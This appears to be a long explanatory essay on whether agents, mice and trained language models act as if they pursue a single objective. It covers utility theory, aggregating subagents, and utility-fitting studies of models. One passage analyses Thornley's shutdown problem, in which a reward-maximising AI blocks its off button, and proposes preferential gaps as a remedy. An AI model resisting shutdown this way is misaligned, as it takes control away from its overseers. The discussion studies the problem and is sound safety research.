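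Ngo borrows a distinction between selection and control from Abram Demski, another AI researcher. An agent that selects compares several options and picks one, while an agent that controls keeps correcting its course. For example, a rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on track and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks control best describes agents that are close to their goal, such as a chief executive who keeps a company growing, whereas a high-school student who wants to become a chief executive has to select a plan first. A commenter disagrees about the student, arguing that the student can try only one career and so has to steer by predictions. As an example closer to selection, the commenter describes a dancer who learns several dances, performs them all and lets a coach pick the best.

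Ngo suggests that people are pursuing a goal even when they choose their goals. They try to maintain a picture of themselves, such as "I'm a good person", by choosing goals that match it and avoiding evidence against it. When a commenter asks where these identities come from, Ngo replies that they fit earlier identities and ultimately derive from what the brain once rewarded. But people can endure torture without giving up an identity. On this account, reward explains how a person acquired a goal, but the person may no longer be maximising reward.

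Steering alone doesn't show that an agent lacks an objective. The pump that removes 0.618 of the excess water at each step only steers, but it also minimises an objective function of the kind Kalman allowed. The pump that overcorrects also steers, but it minimises no function of that kind. To tell whether an agent has such an objective, we have to look at how it corrects its course.

Goal-models also give little guidance on risk. Suppose an architect has to hire one of two builders. One has a 90% chance of completing a plain cathedral, and the other has a 50% chance of completing a magnificent one. A goal-model without scores doesn't determine which builder to hire. Ngo calls the idea of goal-models "fairly inchoate", and it would need a rule for such cases before it could replace expected utility.

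### Turning two levels into one

Gershman accepts the strongest reply to all these proposals, which is that any process with one level for choosing goals and another for pursuing them can be rewritten as a single Markov decision process with a larger state. For example, we can count hunger as part of the environment's state, even though it seems to be a fact about the agent. We can also include the agent's current goal in the state, and treat choosing a goal as an action that changes that part of the state.

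Gershman defends two levels mainly because they save work. If there are 1,000 situations and 10 possible goals, the combined process has 10,000 states. An agent that has already fixed its goal can plan with only 1,000. He also thinks two levels are more psychologically plausible.

Even with a larger state, we can show that the agent maximises one objective only if some reward function for the larger process makes its behaviour optimal. For example, the viewer who wanted an enjoyable evening is now 40 minutes into a bad film. We can add the time already watched to the state, but if only enjoyment counts, the viewer should still leave. To make staying optimal, we have to give finishing the film some value of its own.

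The rewriting also has to put different goals on a common scale. Gershman gives the example of having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. A single objective can make rewards depend on whether the person is a parent, but it then has to include a relative value for a good life with children and a good life without them. If someone has a preferential gap between the two lives, their preferences don't determine that value.

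Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, offer a more detailed single-objective theory, in which executive control itself maximises one quantity. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "GREEN" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. A control signal specifies both the task and how intensely to pursue it, and its expected value is

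$$EVC(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state})\,\text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

The value of an outcome is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best control signal available afterwards. This is the Bellman equation again, with control signals as the actions and an added penalty for mental effort.

Suppose weak, medium and strong control give a person a 60%, 85% and 95% chance of naming the colour correctly, but reduce the expected value by 1, 2 and 4 units. If a correct answer is worth 10 units, the three levels of control have expected values of 5, 6.5 and 5.5, so medium control is best. If a correct answer is worth 30, the expected values are 17, 23.5 and 24.5, so strong control is best.

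The same calculation determines which task to do. A person keeps the current signal until they detect a change that makes another better, such as a falling payoff or a new opportunity. The theory therefore uses a single maximisation to explain how people adopt, hold, interrupt and drop goals.

Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested part of this. Participants put in more effort when good performance earned a larger reward and when it had more influence on whether they got the reward. This supports the theory's account of how hard people try, but it is less direct evidence about which goals they adopt and when they give them up. Shenhav and colleagues also argue that a brain region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex does the calculation. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning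 reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that there is still no consensus about what this region does. The theory's account of behaviour could still be correct if its claim about the brain is wrong.

As it stands, though, the theory implies that people switch tasks as soon as they detect that another is worth more. If people persist longer, we have to add another term to the objective, such as a penalty for switching.

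### An animal that needs food and water

The simplest test of whether one objective can explain goal switching is an animal that alternates between eating and drinking. If each minute at the food and each minute at the water earned a fixed reward, the animal would stay wherever the reward was higher and never switch. So the objective has to depend on the animal's needs.

Suppose an animal's hunger and thirst each rise by 1 every minute. A minute of eating lowers hunger by 4, for a net fall of 3, and drinking does the same for thirst. The animal always attends to whichever need is greater.

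If the food and water are side by side, a single objective fits this rule. As long as neither need reaches zero, hunger plus thirst falls by 2 a minute whichever need the animal attends to. For a given total, the sum of the squares, $h^2 + t^2$, is lowest when the two needs are as close to equal as possible, and attending to the greater need keeps them that way. The rule therefore minimises $h^2 + t^2$ at every step. The objective has to use squares or something similar, because $h + t$ alone would give the animal no reason to prefer either need.

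The same rule works badly if the food and water are a minute's walk apart. Suppose the animal is at the food with a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9. It eats for a minute, which makes them 7 and 10. It is now more thirsty than hungry, so it walks to the water, arriving at 8 and 11, and drinks for a minute, which makes them 9 and 8. Now it is more hungry than thirsty, so it walks back to the food, arriving at 10 and 9 again, and repeats the cycle forever.

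Now suppose the animal keeps its current goal until the matching need falls to 1 or less. It eats for three minutes, walks to the water and drinks for four minutes. After these eight minutes, its hunger is 6 and its thirst is 1, while the animal that follows the greater need has returned for the second time to a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9. If the persistent animal continues, its hunger and thirst eventually settle into a cycle in which their sum stays between 3 and 5.

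This kind of persistence doesn't require a second level. An animal that minimised the total of $h^2 + t^2$ over a long period would do better than one that always followed the greater need, so it must sometimes keep eating when it is more thirsty than hungry. To explain this, we only need to add the animal's location to the state. The animal persists because walking between food and water takes time, and it doesn't need to remember a goal.

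An experimenter could test whether the animal holds on to a goal by picking it up while it is drinking and putting it down at the food, with a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 4. An animal that keeps its goal until it is met would walk back to the water. Another animal with the same needs that was already eating would stay at the food. Their hunger, thirst and location are identical, so an objective that depends only on these can't make walking the only best action for one and staying the only best action for the other. The state must then include the current goal, and the objective must include something like a penalty for dropping a goal before it is met.

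| Behaviour | What the state must include | What the objective must include |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the greater need when food and water are side by side | Hunger and thirst | The squares of both needs |
| Persists because walking takes time | Hunger, thirst and location | The squares, added up over a long period |
| Returns to an unfinished goal after being moved | Hunger, thirst, location and current goal | The squares and a charge for dropping a goal |

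The animal would keep eating however dangerous its thirst became only if the penalty for stopping early exceeded any harm that thirst could do. With a smaller penalty, the animal would switch to drinking once its thirst was bad enough, which is closer to how O'Reilly and colleagues think people give up goals.

The charge for switching goals may correspond to something real, such as the effort of redirecting attention. If it does, researchers should be able to estimate it in one situation and use it to predict when the animal will switch in another. If they have to choose a new charge for each situation, the objective only restates what the animal did, like a utility function that rewards an agent for following its own policy.

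Expected prediction error alone doesn't explain why the animal alternates between food and water. Once the animal knows exactly how good reaching the water is, the expected error is zero, so thirst gives it no reason to go back. Gershman's mixture leaves the water with some value, but that value has to rise with thirst for the animal to alternate. His theory therefore needs hunger and thirst in the state too, and seems better suited to explaining play and exploration than eating and drinking.

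### Inferring changing rewards from mice

Several groups have tried to infer changing rewards from the movements of real animals. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one end point. Ten others had not been deprived of water, and their maze had none.

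The model describes a mouse's reward as a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place in the maze a value. The weights can drift over time. For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues recovered one map with a high value at the water and another with a high value at the entrance, or "home". The water was more rewarding when the mice entered, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other mice also had a home map, and an "explore" map that gave value to many places but a low value to home. For both groups, the model predicted held-out runs much better than models with a fixed reward for each place.

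This is strong evidence against a fixed reward for each place, but it doesn't rule out a fixed reward that also depends on something else, such as thirst. A mouse that wants water when thirsty and home when it isn't would show the same change over a run, because it drinks partway through. Ashwood and colleagues also selected runs that resembled each other, which makes it easier for elapsed time to indicate whether the mouse has drunk.

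Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the drifting weights with sudden switches between separate reward functions. Their model predicted the mice's behaviour better, and they conclude that intentions change in steps. However, the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of switching, because in a simulation their method did better than the drifting model even when both had only one reward function. Zhu and colleagues attribute that part of the improvement to a more accurate way of calculating rewards.

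Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, analysed the thirsty mice's behaviour in stretches of 500 time points instead of about 20. They found three modes, which they call water, home and explore. The chance of switching between modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward depends on its previous location as well as its current one. In explore mode, for example, a mouse at the water gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense because the mice could get water only once every 90 seconds.

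Ke and colleagues account for the dependence on the past by adding the previous location to the state, the same step the rewriting reply relies on. This improved their predictions for the maze, and adding two or three previous locations improved them further. So some of what looks like a changing reward is a fixed reward that depends on recent history. But the model with several modes also did better than a model with a single reward for each place, and its modes were easy to interpret. Visits to the water usually came near the end of a stretch in water mode, as we would expect if the mouse kept that goal until it drank.

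Adding history to the reward doesn't always improve predictions. It made them worse when Ke and colleagues studied mice wandering around an empty arena, although they think this may be due to how they had simplified the data. Five modes fitted these mice, and in two of them the inferred rewards correlated with changes in dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward (correlations of 0.40 and 0.48). This is some independent evidence that the inferred rewards correspond to something in the animal, at least in those modes.

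*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes mouse behaviour as a changing mixture of recurring patterns and derives a changing reward from the mixture. But changing rewards are even harder to identify than fixed ones because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, they may be ambiguous at every step. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, for example that rewards change slowly or switch only a few times. These assumptions partly determine whether the animal seems to drift between goals or jump between them.

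In the maze studies, the competing fixed-reward models included the mouse's position but not its thirst. A fairer test of the single-objective account would let the fixed reward depend on thirst and the time since the last drink, then check whether separate modes still improve the predictions. If they did, the state would probably also have to include the mouse's current goal.

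## Can an agent with several conflicting aims be given one objective?

The mice in the maze seemed to pursue water, home and exploration one at a time, but a single choice often affects several aims at once. Suppose a traveller wants both rest and adventure from the same holiday. We can treat each aim as a subagent, a part of the traveller with its own utility function, then look for a rule that combines them. The same mathematics applies when the parts are separate people, such as a couple planning a trip.

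### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The standard answer is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a version with these conditions:

- Each part's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The preferences of the whole satisfy them too.
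- If every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. This is called Pareto indifference.
- The parts and the whole all use the same probabilities.

The value of any lottery $p$ to the whole must then be a weighted sum of its values to the parts, plus a constant:

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

Suppose the traveller has four options:

| Holiday | Rest | Adventure | Equal weights | Rest counts triple |
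|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Trek | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sailing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

With equal weights the traveller goes sailing, and if rest counts triple the traveller goes to the beach.

The whole has to add the two utilities. Suppose the traveller multiplied them instead, to favour balanced holidays. Cycling would score 0.25, and the beach and the trek would each score 0, so a coin toss between the beach and the trek would also score 0. But cycling and the coin toss both give each part an expected utility of 0.5, so both parts are indifferent between them. Pareto indifference requires the whole to be indifferent too, as it always is when its utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities.

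The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can be negative. Pitis chose the weak Pareto condition partly to allow this. If everyone in a group is indifferent except a sociopath, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. Every weight is positive under a stronger condition, which requires the whole to prefer any change that benefits some part and harms none.

### Dividing a cake

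In 2025 Richard Ngo objected that a weighted sum leaves no room for fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they form a single agent to divide ten cakes. If their weights differ, the person with the higher weight gets all ten. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care how the cakes are divided, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give them all to one person.

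Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes. But an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever loses will be tempted to back out.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, rejects the independence axiom for reasons like these. He thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier agreements, including hypothetical ones. For example, an agent could score each option by multiplying Alice's *expected* utility by Bob's. With one cake that can't be cut, giving it to either person scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference, because it depends only on the two expected utilities, but it violates independence.

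The agent also has to remember the first toss. Once the coin has landed, handing the cake to the winner scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.25, so an agent that considered only what was still possible would toss the coin forever. To avoid this, it has to treat the first toss as binding, which is a form of the resolute choice that Gustafsson rejects.

One commenter replied that Ngo doesn't take linear utility seriously in this example. Suppose Alice and Bob have \$12 between them, and cake will cost \$1 for one of them and \$2 for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money evenly, one gets six cakes and the other three, so each can expect an average of 4.5. An agent that weights their utilities equally spends all the money on whoever gets the lower price, so one gets twelve cakes and the other none, an average of six. If their utility really is linear,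 both should prefer this.

If each extra cake adds less utility than the last, maximising a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can divide the cakes between them. Suppose there are ten cakes and each person's utility is the square root of the number they get. Equal weights give them five each, while doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two.

Ngo accepts these points but thinks they depend on idealised bargaining. Alice and Bob have reasons to lie about how hard it is to supply them with cake, and anyone who learns that they will get nothing has a reason to break the deal.

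Another commenter argued that two agents who merge should never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. The deals that meet this condition maximise some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, with a coin toss to settle ties. Ngo replied that a married couple who divide up their responsibilities will sometimes act inconsistently because they had no chance to talk first. They could avoid this if one of them made every decision and took the other's utility into account, but the other would have to trust that person to keep doing so.

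A third suggestion was that two AI systems could solve the problem of trust by jointly building a successor whose program both can inspect. Ngo thinks this works only if the systems' goals are written explicitly in their programs. A system might also change its goals before the merger to get a better deal, for example by making itself furious whenever it gets no cake.

These problems are serious when separate agents can hide what they want, but much less so when a designer writes down the aims and their weights. The designer's weighted sum may still be unfair, but nobody has to be persuaded to report their utilities honestly. It's less clear which case a human mind resembles.

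### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate. Each subagent may itself consist of smaller ones. The subagents agree on a procedure for making decisions rather than on a utility function. Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by following it. An example is "I cut, you choose", since the person who cuts the cake gets the most by cutting it evenly.

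Ngo starts from active inference, which already treats goals as a kind of prediction, and suggests ways to handle conflict between subagents. They could trade in a prediction market to settle what to expect, and choose plans by auction, with the winner carrying out its plan and receiving the reward. Ngo says a rational subagent would never bid more than the reward it expects, but a commenter pointed out that it might overbid to mislead the others and benefit later.

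Subagents could settle disagreements about values by random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose each of the traveller's two aims is represented by a subagent with one vote. If one subagent votes for the beach and the other for the trek, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If both switch to sailing, they get 0.7 and 0.6, so they have a reason to compromise. But Ngo notes that subagents also have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

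Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this. He cites work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on agents with different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that it will rain and Bob is 80% confident that it won't. Both would rather let Alice choose the holiday if it rains and Bob if it doesn't than toss a coin, because each expects an 80% chance of choosing. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, since it requires shared probabilities. Under such a deal, influence passes to whoever predicts better, as it does in a prediction market.

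That is some support for using markets, but it's far from a general result, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative. Coalitional agency doesn't yet determine what a given set of subagents will choose as a whole, whereas Harsanyi's formula does once we know the weights.

### Keeping a set of utility functions

Instead of choosing weights, an agent can leave some comparisons unsettled. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what becomes of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without completeness. If an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

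$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

If the traveller's set contains one function for rest and one for adventure, the traveller prefers sailing to cycling because both functions rank sailing higher. The traveller has a preferential gap between the beach and the trek because the functions rank them in opposite orders.

Adding a weighted average of the two functions to the set doesn't change the traveller's preferences, since the average agrees with the two functions whenever they agree with each other. So the traveller in effect considers every way of weighting rest against adventure, and prefers one holiday to another only if it scores at least as well under every weighting. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the traveller would have to pick a single weighting.

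The theorem doesn't specify what the agent does when the functions disagree. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) offers an answer by treating the functions as members of a committee, each of whom can veto any change. Suppose one member likes pepperoni and the other likes mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but it will swap either for a pizza with both toppings. Nobody can get it to pay for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with, because it never accepts a change that makes any member worse off.

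Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The number of members it needs is the order dimension of the preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. The committee in the pizza example needs two members. With infinitely many options, a committee may need infinitely many.

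Wentworth's main real example is a financial market in which every trader can refuse a trade. Even if prices stay the same, the market's response to an offer depends on who owns what. Suppose Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market may accept 25,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly everything, it may refuse the same offer. No utility function over the market's total holdings can represent this. Wentworth suggests that people's choices also depend on how they reached their current situation, so a committee may describe them better than a single maximiser.

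One commenter asked which pizza the committee orders when it has none to begin with. Wentworth replied that this depends on the committee's internal structure, which its preferences don't capture. Another commenter worried that incomplete preferences are poor evidence of actual subagents in the mind. Wentworth agreed that a system can behave like a committee without being built as one, but conjectured that evolution would rarely produce such a system, because efficient designs are easier to find by rearranging subagents. The mathematics supports only the claim about behaviour, not this conjecture about evolution.

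### Would the committee sign a contract?

Wentworth later changed his mind. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would do better by making binding agreements, and that these agreements would fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability:

| Offer | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
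| X | +3 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | +3 |

Each offer harms somebody, so the committee vetoes both and gains nothing. But if the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer arrives, each gains 1 on average. The committee then behaves as if it weighted both members equally.

Sometimes the members need to randomise. Suppose offer Y is now worth only +0.5 to the mushroom member. That member would lose 0.25 on average if they accepted both offers, and so would refuse the deal. But the members could agree to always accept Y and to accept X with probability 0.4. The pepperoni member would then gain 0.1 on average and the mushroom member 0.05.

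This contract also maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the mushroom member's utility counts three times as much as the other's, X scores 3 − 3 = 0, so accepting it some of the time loses nothing, and Y scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so accepting it is better than refusing. In general, once random contracts are allowed, any contract that no other contract could improve on for everyone maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, which is the kind of objective Harsanyi's theorem calls for.

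Elliott Thornley, who criticised the argument from exploitation, replies that this works only against agents that consider each offer separately and keep what they have unless every member approves. An agent with preferential gaps can instead compare whole plans. In the first example, the plan to accept either offer is better for both members than the plan to refuse both, so the agent prefers it without any contract. When X arrives, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing, so it can accept without going against its preferences.

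The agent also keeps some gaps in its preferences. It has no preference between a policy of accepting either offer, which is worth 1 to each member on average, and a policy of accepting only X, which is worth 1.5 to one member and −0.5 to the other. Petersen designed the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* to stop such agents from passing up sure gains too.

So Thornley seems right that an agent can take every such gain without completing its preferences. But Wentworth and Lorell are right that the agent would often look to an observer as if its preferences were complete. If the agent can randomise and picks a plan that no other plan dominates, that plan maximises some weighted sum of its aims. Over a long series of choices, the agent may then look as if it had those weights from the start.

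This matters for the plan to use gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, which Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) sets out. Suppose an AI system earns money at each step until somebody switches it off. If it leaves the off button alone, it earns 1 now and has a 10% chance of running long enough to earn another 2, for an expected total of 1.2. If it gives up the first payment to block the button, it has a 90% chance of earning the 2, for an expected total of 1.8. An agent that maximises the expected total will block the button.

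Thornley wants the agent to compare the two actions separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown comes early, leaving the button alone earns 1 and blocking it earns 0. If shutdown comes late, leaving it alone earns 3 and blocking it earns 2. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases, so the agent does that. The agent is much like a committee with one member for each shutdown time. This works only if the members never agree on how much an early shutdown is worth compared with a late one.

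Thornley acknowledges that an agent that faces a wide enough variety of choices will eventually behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Agents also have a reason to protect their existing preferences, but no similar reason to protect their gaps. Thornley tentatively replies that filling a gap between shutdown times would use some resources without improving the result for any particular shutdown time, so an agent that compares actions by their results at each shutdown time wouldn't fill it.

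### Parts that differ in patience

Even if the parts agree on weights, they may disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted parts, and both value a reward at its full size when it arrives. For each step of delay, the patient part multiplies that value by 0.9 and the impatient part by 0.5. The agent can have a reward of 1, or wait one more step for a reward of 1.38.

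| When the smaller reward is available | Total value of 1 | Total value of 1.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.38 × (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 1.93 |
| In one step | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 1.38 × (0.81 + 0.25) ≈ 1.46 |

If the smaller reward is available now, the agent takes it. If the smaller reward will be available in one step, the agent plans to wait for the larger one. But when that step comes, the agent abandons its plan and takes the smaller reward. The same reversal happens whenever the larger reward is between about 1.32 and 1.43.

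The patient part always prefers to wait, and the impatient part never does. The agent's overall preference still reverses because delay shrinks the impatient part's values faster, so the patient part has more influence on distant choices than on immediate ones.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Dynamic consistency requires that an agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If the parts can have any discount factors, no way of combining them satisfies this condition together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and Pareto indifference. (Pitis also assumes that each part has some influence on the whole.)

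The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which the value to the whole is $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$. If the whole is consistent, a delay of one step must multiply its value by some discount factor $\gamma$. But $\gamma$ has to be 0.9 for two futures that differ only for the patient part, and 0.5 for two that differ only for the impatient part. A consistent whole can't have both discount factors, so its parts must have the same one.

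The way out is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each part's weight by that part's discount factor:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\gamma_i$$

In the example, the weights after one step are 0.9 and 0.5. The reward of 1 is then worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and waiting is worth 1.38 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.46. The agent used these same numbers when it made its plan, so it waits.

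The agent's rewards now depend on its history, although each part's rewards depend only on the latest step. Adding memory to the state makes the rewards Markov again, as it did for the dispatcher who wanted both routes checked. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each part.

Pitis gives the example of a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.2, the most of any plan. So the agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. If it resets its weights every morning, it makes the same choice each day and ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.

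If the agent remembers its weights instead, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work a weight of 0.9. Starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work.

Economists have long described self-control problems as conflicts between parts of a person. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. In the example with the two rewards, a doer would take the smaller reward of 1. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later reward at about 1.24 and so would give up as much as 0.24 to make the smaller reward unavailable. People do something like this when they put savings into an account that penalises early withdrawals.

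Pitis's rule gradually moves an agent from a compromise towards the planner. The patient part has half the total weight at first, 64% after one step, 76% after two and more than 99% after ten. An agent that reliably follows the rule doesn't need a locked account, but a person who can't keep to yesterday's weights still needs one.

If the agent remembers its weights, its first preferences govern everything it does afterwards. That seems wrong if its tastes change, or if later steps represent later generations of people. Pitis therefore proposes historical discounting, a compromise in which the agent mixes its remembered weights with fresh ones at each step.

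In one of his examples, the procrastinator's taste for constant play gradually gives way to a taste for playing once every ten days. If the agent always keeps the first day's weights, it plays once and then only works, a plan worth 3.2 by the first day's standards. If it forgets past weights completely, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth about 2.64. If it gives the remembered weights a 90% share at each step, it plays for a day, works for 14 and then plays every tenth day. That plan is worth about 3.11 by the first day's standards, so the agent can eventually follow its new tastes while losing little by its old ones.

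## Do trained AI models behave as if they had one objective?

A designer can combine several aims into one reward and train a model on it. The training process then has a single objective, but the model may not. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. A model that scores well might be aiming at the score, aiming at what the designer had in mind, or just following a collection of habits that happened to score well.

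Small game-playing agents provided early evidence that a trained model can pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Around 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right-hand end anyway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 new environments, and suggest that salient features influence what such agents pursue.

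### How a behaviour spreads in training

Language models first learn to predict text and to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour gains ground. If it appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the answers, and those answers have a mean advantage of $\bar{A}$ over the group's average score, each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight by

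$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and answers that show it score $g$ standard deviations higher. Advantages average to zero, so $\bar{A} = (1-\pi)g$ and the gain is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)g$. A behaviour that appears in half of the answers gains about 25 times as fast as one with the same $g$ that appears in 1% of them, and a behaviour that never appears can't gain at all. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives, arguing that exploration determines which motives are ever evaluated by the reward.

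Training can reinforce a behaviour that doesn't cause the higher score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but it became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. Similarly, a model might become more cheerful in training just because its better answers happen to be cheerful.

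These dynamics seem fairly predictable. The Beam researchers compared predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs and found that they could forecast behaviours more accurately by combining starting frequency with advantage under the reward. But a formula for how each behaviour spreads doesn't show whether the surviving behaviours serve one aim, so we have to test trained models to find out.

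### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

The best-known evidence for a single objective comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times in each order, because a model's answers can vary.

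To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To get the chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, they divided the difference between the two means by the standard deviation of the difference in utility:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

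The chance of choosing $x$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

They also tested for several properties that an expected-utility maximiser would have:

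| Property | Measure | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How confidently the model picks the same outcome across versions of a question | More confident |
| Transitivity | How often its preferences among three random outcomes form a cycle | Below 1% in the largest |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes | Smaller |
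| Utility maximisation | How often an unrestricted answer names the option with the highest fitted utility | Above 60% in the largest |

The figure for cycles is impressive. Two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

The result for lotteries is informative because it was not built into the method. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure utility differences from choices between lotteries, so a lottery's utility automatically equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues instead infer these differences from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, which does not guarantee that match. The gap between a lottery's utility and the average also shrank when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the value it gave to a Democrat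 winning the 2028 presidential election was close to a weighted average of the values it gave to particular candidates winning. Across models, this gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Another experiment used 20 small scenarios in which some situations make a good ending more likely than others. Larger models valued the earlier situations roughly according to the endings they were likely to lead to, as the Bellman equation requires. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so it seems to reflect how events lead to one another in the real world.

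Mazeika and colleagues' results on delayed payments fit a single objective less well. They offered models a choice between \$1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, fitted GPT-4o's choices much better than the exponential curve that a constant discount factor produces. The hyperbolic fit was also better in more capable models.

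A model that discounts hyperbolically, and always measures delay from the present, can plan to wait for a larger sum but then take a smaller, earlier one when it becomes available, like the agent whose parts differed in patience. A utility function can therefore fit all of a model's choices today without fitting its choices over time.

### Order, wording and character

When two outcomes are close in value, a model often gives the same letter whichever order they appear in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something, rather than a defect in its preferences. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were \$3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to \$10,000, and the car when they lowered it to \$1,000.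 Counting "always A" as a 50–50 split also made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

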